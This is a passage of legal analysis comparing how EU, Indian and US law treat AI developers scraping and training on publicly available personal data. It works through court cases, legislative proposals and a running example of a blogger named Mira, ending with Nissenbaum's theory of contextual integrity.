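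The court took June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start training, as the date from which users could expect their posts to become training data. Many posts were much older. People who wrote on Facebook in 2012 could not have expected anyone to train a chatbot on their posts, but the court refused the injunction for those posts too. So it did not treat the lack of an expectation as decisive, at least where users could still object. Letting a company's own announcement fix the date from which people should have expected its conduct also benefits the company.

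Sensitive data was the harder issue. The court considered that users who had put such data in public posts had manifestly made it public. That reasoning does not cover other people mentioned in those posts, such as a colleague whose illness a user describes. For them, the court drew on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data would take effect only when the person asked Meta to remove the data. This places the burden on people who may have no Facebook account and so would not have received Meta's notice.

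The ruling gives only limited support for AI training in general. The court made a summary, provisional assessment of the facts and law in an urgent procedure, and it did not refer the question about third parties to the Court of Justice. Meta was also using posts from its own platforms, whose users it could notify and offer a form. A company that scrapes the open web has no such relationship with the people whose data it collects, so it would need other safeguards to get the same result.

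In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding the merits, so the case does not establish whether the training was lawful.

### The proposal to write AI into the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle part of this dispute through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would have recognised the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and would also have to give people an unconditional right to object. That right is stronger than the one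 in the present Article 21, under which people must give grounds.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first rejected the proposed article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported an explicit stance against it in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. The headline overstated the effect, because without the article developers could still have relied on legitimate interest, as they do now.

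On 21 May a revised text, published as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included a recital stating that AI development may rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not itself a rule, and this one repeated the balancing test. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that little simplification remained for AI, citing the removal of Article 88c.

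By September the article was back under a new number. ETUCE, a federation of European teachers' unions, objected to a leaked draft containing an Article 88bis in its statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that some governments objected as well. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real personal data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out a particular technology.

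The position the Council adopted on 21 October includes Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the article would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of that ground. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground.

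The Council's position would also create an exception for special category data that ends up in training sets incidentally. A company could not collect such data on purpose and would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception resembles the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*, but developers would no longer have to argue that they are like search engines.

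noyb, the privacy organisation that Schrems founded, is the best-known opponent. In noyb's *AI* (2026), it calls the text a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' commercial interests would in general prevail over people's rights, including the rights of people who have never been their customers and of those who posted decades ago. It adds that the safeguards are empty, since the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply even if Article 88bis did not mention them.

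noyb is right about the safeguards, at least for scrapers that rely on legitimate interest, because Article 21 already covers them. The Council has also dropped the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed. But noyb's claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful is hard to square with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test survives. The more realistic danger is that regulators and courts would take the new article as a signal and strike the balance in developers' favour more readily.

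The main argument for the change is legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the recognition of legitimate interest as a gain because it would remove uncertainty that has hindered European AI development. Developers do face uncertainty, as the Italian fine and its annulment show. But a rule that AI development can be a legitimate interest mainly settles a condition that developers already meet easily. They would still not know whether their safeguards were good enough or how much people's expectations count.

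The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, and Parliament, Council and Commission can negotiate the final text only after that. According to Ströbele Romero, the two members leading Parliament's work disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. They have more than 1,500 amendments to consider. The existing GDPR applies until a new law takes effect.

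### How the rules apply to Mira

Suppose that Mira lives in the EU and that a developer scrapes the web to train a general language model.

The developer has the strongest case for training on Mira's 300 blog posts. She published them herself on an open site, and the EDPB uses that kind of page as an example of what people can more readily expect others to process. A developer with good safeguards could probably train on most of them. If Mira had blocked crawlers through robots.txt, her expectations would weigh against the developer.

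Whether the developer can lawfully use the podcast depends on what it is building. Transcripts raise much the same questions as the blog, apart from what guests reveal about other people. If a guest described his brother's depression, the developer would have to rely on the uncertain argument from *GC and Others*. Using the recordings to build a voice generator is riskier, and in the EDPB's view it would fail without extra safeguards.

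Mira did not publish the photograph, so the developer can't infer much about her expectations from the fact that it is online. But a picture of her at a party is not normally special category data, and legitimate interest might cover training on it if the developer blurred faces or took similar precautions.

The business register is public by law, but after *Satamedia* her entry is still subject to the GDPR. The EDPB's draft recommends government registries as reliable sources when a developer wants accurate data, but elsewhere it suggests leaving out online registers if people can't be expected to know how accessible their entries are. A cautious developer would leave the entry out, since it would be of little use in training a language model.

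Mira's post about her illness is health data. She deliberately put it where anyone could read it, so she has very probably made it manifestly public, and the developer could then use it if that use also passed the legitimate interest test. Under *Schrems*, however, her post does not permit a company to gather her low-salt recipes, a friend's remark about a hospital visit and her posts on other sites to build a fuller picture of her health.

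## How far does India's exemption for publicly available data reach?

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, which India's Parliament passed in August of that year, excludes some publicly available personal data from its scope entirely under section 3(c)(ii). The GDPR, by contrast, treats publication as one factor among several. A company that trains on excluded data has no obligations under the Act to the person concerned, but it will usually need that person's consent to train on other personal data.

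### What section 3(c)(ii) excludes

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act excludes personal data that the data principal, the person the data is about, made publicly available or caused to be made publicly available. It also excludes data that someone else published because a law in force in India required them to. The Act still covers personal data that reached the web in any other way, however many people can see it.

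The statute illustrates the exemption with a case much like Mira's. A woman makes her personal data public on social media while blogging her views, and the Act "shall not apply".

Under the Act, a company that collects such data does not have to obtain consent, give notice, keep the data secure, report a leak or delete anything. The data principal cannot complain to the regulator, the Data Protection Board, and the special rules for children do not apply. The Act has no stricter category for health or sexuality, so a published diagnosis gets no more protection than any other published personal data. Darugar and Rajkotwala, in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, point out that the exclusion has no limit of scale, purpose or time, and that the statute gives no reason why public availability should remove all protection. In Singapore, by contrast, a company may use publicly available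 data without consent but must still meet its other duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*.

Some practitioners read the exemption too broadly. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* says the Act does not cover datasets scraped from public web pages and social media profiles. That is true only of what people post about themselves. A public profile also shows the names and faces of other people, who may not have published anything. India Briefing, a guide for businesses, is closer to the Act's text when it warns companies that information is not exempt just because they can find it online.

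### When the Act takes effect

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The definitions and the provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The second phase began on 13 November 2026 and covers only consent managers, businesses that will handle people's consents for them. The main duties start on 13 May 2027, so the exclusion has no practical effect until then. The Board could not enforce much either, because it lacked a chairperson and members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quotes an official who said that the government had not finalised these appointments by 14 November.

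Developers probably cannot avoid the Act by scraping before May 2027. Its definition of processing includes storage, so a company that still holds a scraped archive then will be processing it. The Act covers foreign developers if their processing is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, but not if they scrape Indian blogs and offer nothing in India.

### Why the boundary matters so much

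Section 4 allows processing on only two grounds, consent and "certain legitimate uses". The second is a closed list that includes medical emergencies, disasters, state benefits and employment, so it has little in common with legitimate interest under the GDPR despite the similar name. The item closest to AI training covers data that someone voluntarily provides to a company for a specified purpose, as when a pharmacy customer asks for a receipt by text message. It doesn't cover scraping, because people don't provide their data to the scraper in this sense.

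That leaves consent, which must be free, specific and informed. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and that the person agreed. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it practically impossible for scrapers to identify and contact everyone whose data they collect.

The Indian Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's balancing test, which counts safeguards in a developer's favour. It requires consent for items it covers and imposes no duties for items outside it, regardless of how carefully a developer filters its data or tests for memorisation.

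Even where the Act applies, people whose data a company scraped have weak remedies. Sections 11 and 12 give rights of access and erasure only against a company to which the person previously gave consent. Someone the company never asked for consent can still complain to the Board, which may impose a penalty if it finds a significant breach.

The Act exempts processing for research, archiving or statistics if the processing is necessary for that purpose and nobody uses the data to take a decision specific to a data principal. The processing must also meet the standards in the Second Schedule to the government's 2025 rules (EY, 2025). The exemption does not expressly exclude companies, but Darugar and Rajkotwala doubt that commercial training would often qualify, because developers sell models that rank, recommend and profile people. This objection is strong for a recruitment tool but weaker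 for a general chatbot, which may never influence a decision about anyone in its training data. A chatbot's developer would have more trouble with the first condition, because it would have to show that building a product for sale is "necessary for research".

### What the text leaves open

Suppose a stranger copies Mira's post about her illness onto another site. He is not the data principal, and no law obliged him to publish it. If the exclusion applies to the information itself, his copy is outside the Act because Mira published the same facts first. If it applies to each copy separately, a company that scrapes his page needs her consent. The Act defines data as a "representation of information", which slightly favours the second reading, since his page is arguably a separate representation. Under that reading, though, a developer could freely take Mira's words from her blog but not from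 a page that quotes her, which would be odd.

The Act applies to new material that others write about Mira, because she did not publish it. This seems to include newspaper articles. Legal experts quoted in Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) warn that the Act has no clear exemption for such reporting, whereas EU law lets member states create one.

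The word "caused" could shrink this category. Kaur and Thakare, two law students at the National Law School in Bengaluru, ask whether a person causes publication when a friend tags her in a public photograph, or when her name appears in the minutes of a meeting she attended. The Board and the courts will make the final decision, so Kaur and Thakare overstate the problem when they say the word gives companies almost unlimited discretion. But the company decides first, and outsiders are unlikely to see how it decided.

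A related question is whether data counts as public when a platform's default settings made it visible. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Board to count data as public only if the person made a meaningful choice to publish it, which resembles the European Court of Justice's approach to sensitive data. The Board could adopt this reading, but the exemption's text does not require it.

The exclusion is harder to apply to deleted posts because it covers data that "is made" publicly available, which could describe either a past act or a continuing state. On the first reading, data that was online for a single evening permanently loses the Act's protection. On the second, deleting a post would bring every stored copy back under the Act, and companies would need consent for data they had collected without needing it. Many of the links in CommonPool no longer work, so the choice between these readings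 affects a great deal of data.

The Act also does not settle who must prove how an item became public. Its rule placing the burden of proof on the company covers only consent. A company relying on the exclusion would probably have to show that it applies, since it knows where it found the item and the complainant usually does not. India Briefing advises companies to record how each kind of data entered the public domain. This may be unrealistic for a large scrape, and policy experts cited in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout* (2025) call the requirement extremely difficult to apply to massive, mixed datasets.

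Mixed datasets cause less legal trouble in India than under the GDPR's rule on sensitive data. Darugar and Rajkotwala argue that the Indian Act applies only to the items in such a dataset that do not qualify for the exemption. This helps a developer little if it cannot tell which items qualify.

### What ministers have told Parliament

Ministers have largely ignored the exemption in section 3(c)(ii) when describing the law. In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for information technology, told the upper house that companies scraping public user data must comply with the Act, including its consent requirement. He repeated this in a written answer of 7 February 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025). The answer mentions penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but that is the maximum for failing to keep data secure.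 The maximum for processing without consent is 500 million rupees.

The answers are correct only for data that others posted, but the question was about publicly available user data in general, and Prasada drew no distinction. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the statute and the government's position "simply do not align". An answer in Parliament cannot amend the statute, so a court would start from its text, including the illustration that contradicts the minister.

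The government has also relied on the exclusion when it was useful. Critics feared that the Act would weaken India's right-to-information law. According to Lokmat Times, the IT minister replied in a letter that section 3 protects transparency because the Act does not apply to data that someone has a legal duty to publish. Rediff (2026) reported that the Home Ministry went further in March 2026, telling a parliamentary committee that intelligence agencies scrape only public information, so "privacy is never violated". This is the licence argument stated plainly, and the Act does not support it. Public information about an identifiable person is still personal data under the Act's definition, or Parliament would not have needed to exclude it.

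A developer that follows the text therefore takes some risk that the Board, whose members the government appoints, will follow the ministers, and some risk that the exclusion will be struck down. Kaur and Thakare argue that the exclusion violates the right to privacy that the Supreme Court recognised in *Puttaswamy* (2017), because its wording is vague and laws elsewhere show that less drastic rules would work. The difficulty with their argument is that section 3(c)(ii) leaves private companies unregulated but does not order any intrusion, so the argument depends on their view that *Puttaswamy* obliges the state to protect people from such companies. The Supreme Court is already considering a challenge to the Act, but *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the exemptions for state bodies.

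### The industry's request for a wider exemption

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, asked the government to remove the Act's barriers to training and fine-tuning on publicly available personal data. According to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*, IAMAI argued that companies cannot feasibly check whether each person published their data voluntarily. Data that someone published under a legal duty may resurface elsewhere long afterwards, where a scraper can't recognise it. IAMAI also argued that the burden of checking would fall hardest on startups.

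Because an amendment would take time, IAMAI asked the government to use its power under Section 17(5) for companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models. That section lets the government suspend any provision of the Act for chosen companies, and the power lasts five years from the Act's commencement.

Two IAMAI members, the telecoms company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed, though Inc42 does not report their reasons. Bansal (2025), in *IAMAI Bats For DPDP Act's Exemption For AI Training*, argued that the association avoids deeper questions by presenting the matter as a race with the United States and China.

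IAMAI is right that checking is hard, as the audit of CommonPool showed. But the Act already doesn't protect people who published their own data, so a wider exemption for public data would mostly affect people whose data someone else published, such as the child in the hospital photograph. These people are hard to identify, but that doesn't mean they agreed to anything. As a compromise, Sahay suggests temporarily relieving startups and researchers of some duties if they secure the data and limit what they use it for. According to India Briefing, the Act still had no separate rule for AI training as of September 2026.

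### Section 43 of the Information Technology Act

Data outside the privacy statute is still subject to other laws, including copyright. Ministers usually cite section 43 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which makes people liable to pay compensation if they access a computer or copy its data without permission from the owner or person in charge.

Whether section 43 applies then depends on whether the owner of an open website has given permission by putting it online. Sahay thinks the section does not really address the scraping of openly visible sites. It fits better when a scraper gets past a login or a technical block. In either case, the permission that counts comes from whoever runs the computer, so if a platform hosts Mira's podcast and allows scraping, section 43 gives her little help.

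### Mira's five items in India

Suppose Mira lives in India, her business register is Indian, and a developer with Indian customers scrapes her material after May 2027.

| Item | Indian Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| 300 blog posts | Outside the Act | Probably lawful with safeguards |
| 40 podcast episodes | Her words and voice are outside; private facts about a guest's brother need his consent | Transcripts much like the blog; a voice generator needs extra safeguards |
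| Post about her illness | Outside the Act | Lawful if she manifestly made it public and the use passes the legitimate interest test |
| Friend's photograph | Needs Mira's consent, unless she caused its publication | Legitimate interest might cover it, with precautions |
| Business register entry | Outside the Act | Covered, and a cautious developer would leave it out |

India is more permissive than the EU about everything Mira published herself. A developer could fine-tune a model on her posts to imitate her without breaching the Act, though Indian courts recognise personality rights, which a later section covers. The developer could also use her account of her illness without any safeguards, but would need her consent to use a picture of her at a party that someone else posted.

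If the developer instead inferred Mira's illness from her low-salt recipes, Mira could argue that the Act applies because she published the recipes but not the diagnosis. The Act does not expressly address inferences, so the Board would have to decide.

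## What have US courts decided about scraping public pages?

The United States has no general privacy statute comparable to the GDPR or the Indian Act. American lawsuits over scraping therefore rely on laws with other purposes, chiefly a federal anti-hacking statute, contract law and copyright law. Solove and Hartzog found that most of these suits are between companies, so the courts have mostly decided whether a platform may block a scraper, not whether the people whose data was scraped consented.

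### The hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. Violations are crimes, and victims can also sue. Platforms used to argue that scrapers broke this law if they ignored a platform's terms or a warning letter.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as certain files or folders. Viewing information they can already access for a bad reason is not enough. The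 Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, and left open whether a written policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

The best-known American case about scraping is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view and sold employers predictions about which of their employees were likely to be recruited by competitors. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, and hiQ sued. A trial judge ordered LinkedIn to allow the scraping while the case was pending. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, which did not involve scraping, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result.

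In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit distinguished computers that are open to everyone from computers that require permission. Public web pages are in the first group, so the court thought LinkedIn's letter banning hiQ probably did not make hiQ's later visits unauthorised, though the analysis would have been different if the pages had required a password.

The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court was reviewing a temporary order, so hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about the law. LinkedIn had chosen to rely only on the CFAA at that stage, and the court expressed no view on other possible claims, such as trespass.

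hiQ eventually lost. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which banned scraping, and its contractors had used fake profiles. In November 2022 the trial judge ruled that both practices breached the agreement, although some of hiQ's defences remained undecided. The following month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. People often cite the case to show that scraping public pages is legal in the United States, but it only supports the claim that scraping them is probably not hacking.

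### Contract and copyright in the Bright Data cases

After *hiQ*, platforms that wanted to stop scraping relied mainly on contract law. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. According to Ropes & Gray, US courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepts by ticking a box. They are reluctant to enforce terms that supposedly bind anyone who browses the site, unless the visitor knew about them or the site made them hard to miss.

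Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts and so had accepted Meta's terms. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had also presided over *hiQ* in the trial court, ruled that the terms governed people's use of their accounts and did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had not shown that Bright Data scraped anything while logged in, and it soon dropped the rest of the case. The decision depended on how Meta had worded its terms. A platform can write terms that cover every visitor, but it must then show that a logged-out visitor agreed to them.

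X, formerly Twitter, sued the same company. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed its claims on different grounds, largely because federal copyright law displaced them. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence to use them, which does not give it the right to forbid copying. Copyright owners have that right, subject to exceptions such as fair use. If X could forbid copying through its terms, it would gain something like a copyright in other people's posts, without those exceptions. X also complained about the burden on its servers, but Alsup found that it had not adequately alleged any real harm to them.

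On this reasoning, authors keep the right to refuse copying. That helps people who write posts but not people who only appear in them. For example, the unconscious child in the CommonPool photograph presumably doesn't own the copyright to it.

### Where the AI cases stand

Reddit, a discussion site that sells AI companies access to its users' posts, sued Anthropic in June 2025. It alleges that Anthropic declined to buy a licence and scraped the posts anyway to train its chatbot, Claude. Reddit does not own its users' copyrights, so it brought five claims under state law, including breach of contract, trespass on its servers and interference with its agreements with users. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copying and that federal copyright law overrode them.

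Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Judge Trina Thompson rejected this argument in March 2026 and returned the case to a state court in San Francisco. She reasoned that copyright does not cover what the claims concerned, which was how Anthropic gained access, the strain on Reddit's servers, false statements to Reddit, and Reddit's privacy commitments to its users.

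Her approach is hard to reconcile with Alsup's, but her order decided only which court would hear the case. She did write that the user agreement binds Anthropic. As Rijo points out, though, that statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. The case could matter a great deal to developers because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract. (A later section covers the fair-use rulings on training.)

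Reddit's other suit, from October 2025, relies on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Reddit blocks most scrapers but licenses its posts to Google, which shows extracts in its search results. Reddit (2025) alleged that three scraping companies, including SerpApi, took the extracts from Google instead. They allegedly disguised their bots as ordinary people and opened almost three billion results pages in two weeks. Reddit also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, for using SerpApi's tool.

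According to Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026), Reddit says it planted a post as a trap that only Google's crawler could see, and that the post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

SerpApi and Perplexity asked a federal judge in New York to dismiss Reddit's case, arguing that Google's bot-detection system, SearchGuard, cannot control access to pages that any human may read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed on 31 July 2026 and compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to other visitors. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported that Perplexity had also argued that merely buying scraped data is not a violation. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had run the searches itself. The main claims can therefore proceed,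 but Reddit still has to prove them.

The New York ruling treats public pages quite differently from *hiQ*. A page that anyone can open has no access barrier under the hacking statute, but in the New York court's view, a page can be open to people and still closed to bots under section 1201. The licence argument assumes that anyone who may read a page may also copy it by machine, and the court rejected that assumption for sites with a working barrier.

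A California judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains that Google had not plausibly alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appeared in its results. The New York judge distinguished Reddit's case on this point because Reddit had described licence terms that required Google to protect Reddit's content. The California judge dismissed Google's revised complaint on 9 November and gave Google until the end of the month to try again. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

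In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein held in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201, which Sookman (2025) describes as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Stein compared the file, which asks crawlers to stay away but does not block them, to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Large platforms can pay for systems that detect bots, but a blogger may have only robots.txt.

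### Where are the people in these cases?

In these cases, it is mostly companies that raise the interests of the people whose data is scraped, as part of their own arguments. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn said that scraping threatened its members' privacy and therefore its own goodwill. It noted that more than 50 million members had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from announcing changes to their profiles, perhaps because they did not want their employers to know they were looking for work. hiQ's product could have revealed such job searches to employers.

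The Ninth Circuit agreed that LinkedIn's concern about its members' privacy had some merit, but doubted that people with public profiles expected privacy. It noted that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool that alerted them to profile changes. Selling that tool is a good reason to distrust LinkedIn as a defender of privacy, but weak evidence about what the members wanted. The court weighed LinkedIn's interest in stopping hiQ against hiQ's survival as a business, and no member was a party to the case.

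Reddit's users came closer to having their interests considered. The New York judge paid particular attention to the button that lets users delete their posts, because it helps people talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. A scraper that keeps deleted posts undermines this. But the judge counted the harm as damage to Reddit's reputation, and any compensation would go to Reddit. A victory for Reddit would not keep the posts out of AI products either, since Reddit licenses them to Google and OpenAI.

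SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, argued the opposite in a blog post quoted by PR Newswire (2026), saying that Reddit's users had "posted publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wanted to monetise their work. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, likewise objects that companies use such suits to charge for access to the open web, and that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts. These criticisms of Reddit are fair, but users who gave their posts away freely did not thereby agree to let SerpApi sell them.

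Individuals have occasionally sued AI developers for scraping their data. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California dismissed such a complaint in May 2024 because it was so long and cluttered that he could not properly assess the claims. He did not decide whether the training was lawful.

### Clearview AI

The main US case about whether people themselves had agreed to the use of their data concerns Clearview AI, a company that scraped billions of photographs from social networks, news sites and other public pages. Its software located each face, converted its geometry into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint, and stored it with a link to the source. A police officer could then upload a picture of a stranger, and the software would calculate a faceprint for it, find the closest matches and show the pages they came from, which often gave the person's name.

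The photographs were already public, but the index let people use them to identify a stranger they saw in the street.

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Private companies must notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their voiceprints or scans of their face geometry. The act has no exception for scans that a company makes from public photographs. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, without proving financial loss.

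The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act in 2020. Clearview claimed a free-speech right to use public photographs, but the Illinois court let the case proceed. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to any customer in Illinois, including the police. It can still sell to police forces in other states. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the time.

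Foreign regulators went further. Canada's privacy commissioners concluded in 2021 that Clearview had carried out mass surveillance and rejected its defence that the photographs were publicly available. Australia's regulator ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it, so these decisions have been hard to enforce.

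The Illinois act works because it regulates what a company makes from a photograph, whether or not the photograph was public. But it covers only biometric data, such as face scans and voiceprints. A developer that trains a language model on someone's diary collects none, and Illinois has no equivalent law for writing.

### What state privacy laws leave out

Around twenty states have passed general privacy statutes, and these typically exclude "publicly available" information. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the best known. It applies to larger businesses, and it treats information as publicly available if it falls into one of three groups:

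- information lawfully available from government records
- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public
- information disclosed by someone the person had shared it with, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience

The third group makes this exclusion wider than India's. Under the Indian Act, Mira keeps her rights over what a friend posts about her unless she caused the publication. In California, she may lose them if she told the friend something without limiting who else could know. The second group also protects a business that is wrong about who published something, if its belief was reasonable. California's Act separately excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern.

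The California Consumer Privacy Act limits its exclusion for publicly available information. Biometric information does not qualify if a business collected it without the person's knowledge, so Clearview could not rely on the exclusion for its faceprints. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general said that an inference a business draws to build a profile of someone can be personal information even if the business found the underlying facts in public sources. Since 2025, the Act has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

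Even information that the Act covers gets less protection than it would in Europe or India. A business generally does not need consent or a legal ground to collect it. People can ask what a business holds and tell it not to sell the data, but they can have data deleted only if the business collected it from them directly, which excludes scraped data. Only public authorities can enforce the Act, except in the case of some data breaches.

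### Is scraping protected speech?

Legislators exclude public information from privacy laws partly because they worry about violating the First Amendment's protection of speech. Scrapers rely above all on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont banned selling or using these records for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 and stated that creating and sharing information is speech.

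A defender of scraping can argue that if creating and sharing information is speech, gathering it should also have some protection, since people cannot share what they were not allowed to collect. On this view, the government would need a strong justification for a law against training on public pages, because the law would restrict what developers may learn from material that everyone else may read.

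In the main reply, *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015), law professor Neil Richards argued that Vermont's law failed because it was selective. Researchers and insurers could use the records, but drug companies could not use them to sell drugs, so the state was disfavouring particular speakers and a particular message. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances. On this reading, *Sorrell* does not threaten an ordinary privacy law that applies to everyone.

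The ACLU's case against Clearview supports this reply. The Illinois judge accepted that making faceprints deserved some First Amendment protection, but held that the biometric law was a justified limit because it served an important privacy interest and did not single out any message. But this was one state trial court, and a language model produces text, which is closer to ordinary speech than a face index is. A general rule about personal data would be safer from a First Amendment challenge than a law that restricted AI training but let advertisers and data brokers use the same pages, which would look more like Vermont's.

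### Mira in California

Suppose Mira lives in California and a large AI developer scrapes all five items.

The blogger's 300 posts are publicly available because she published them, so the state's privacy act does not protect them. Scraping them is probably not hacking. A notice at the bottom of her blog prohibiting AI training would be hard to enforce as a contract unless the developer knew about it. Under *Ziff Davis*, a robots.txt file would not help her bring a section 1201 claim. Her best remaining claim would be for copyright infringement.

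California's stricter rules for sensitive information, such as health data, do not apply to publicly available information, so the post about her illness gets no extra protection. But the attorney general's opinion suggests that the act would cover an inference that she is ill if a company drew it from her low-salt recipes and added it to a profile of her.

Mira's podcast episodes are public too. It is less clear whether the story about a guest's brother counts as public, because the brother may have told it in confidence. A company that turned the recordings into a voiceprint to identify Mira without her knowledge could not use the exclusion. A company that only wanted to generate a similar voice could argue that it was not collecting biometric information. If that argument succeeded, she would have to rely on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name,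 likeness or, in some states, voice.

The law's treatment of the friend's photograph depends on the state and the use. In California, a developer could argue that Mira let her friend take the picture and never restricted who could see it. If she lived in Illinois, a company would need her written consent to make a faceprint from it, but not to train an image model that never scans her face. California's act excludes her business register entry, however the developer uses it, because the entry comes from government records.

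## What does contextual integrity say about training on public information?

Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its social context. European, Indian and American law all give some weight to whether information is public, though they define "public" differently. Nissenbaum thinks the distinction between public and private is the wrong place to start. If she is right, anyone might be free to read Mira's blog without a developer being free to copy it and train on it. The theory should help us tell when this is the case.

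### Why Nissenbaum rejects the public/private divide

In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM database that would have listed about 120 million Americans with their addresses, marital status, household income and likely purchases. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled it in January 1991. Executives maintained that the plan was not wrong because it would have used only non-sensitive information from the public domain.

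In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) asked why theories of privacy gave the protesters so little support. Most of these theories protected either a private sphere, such as the home, or intimate information. Critics opposed protecting anything else with what she calls a "knock-down" argument, that stopping people from noticing and discussing what happens in public would restrict their freedom too much, and the Lotus executives applied the same reasoning to a database.

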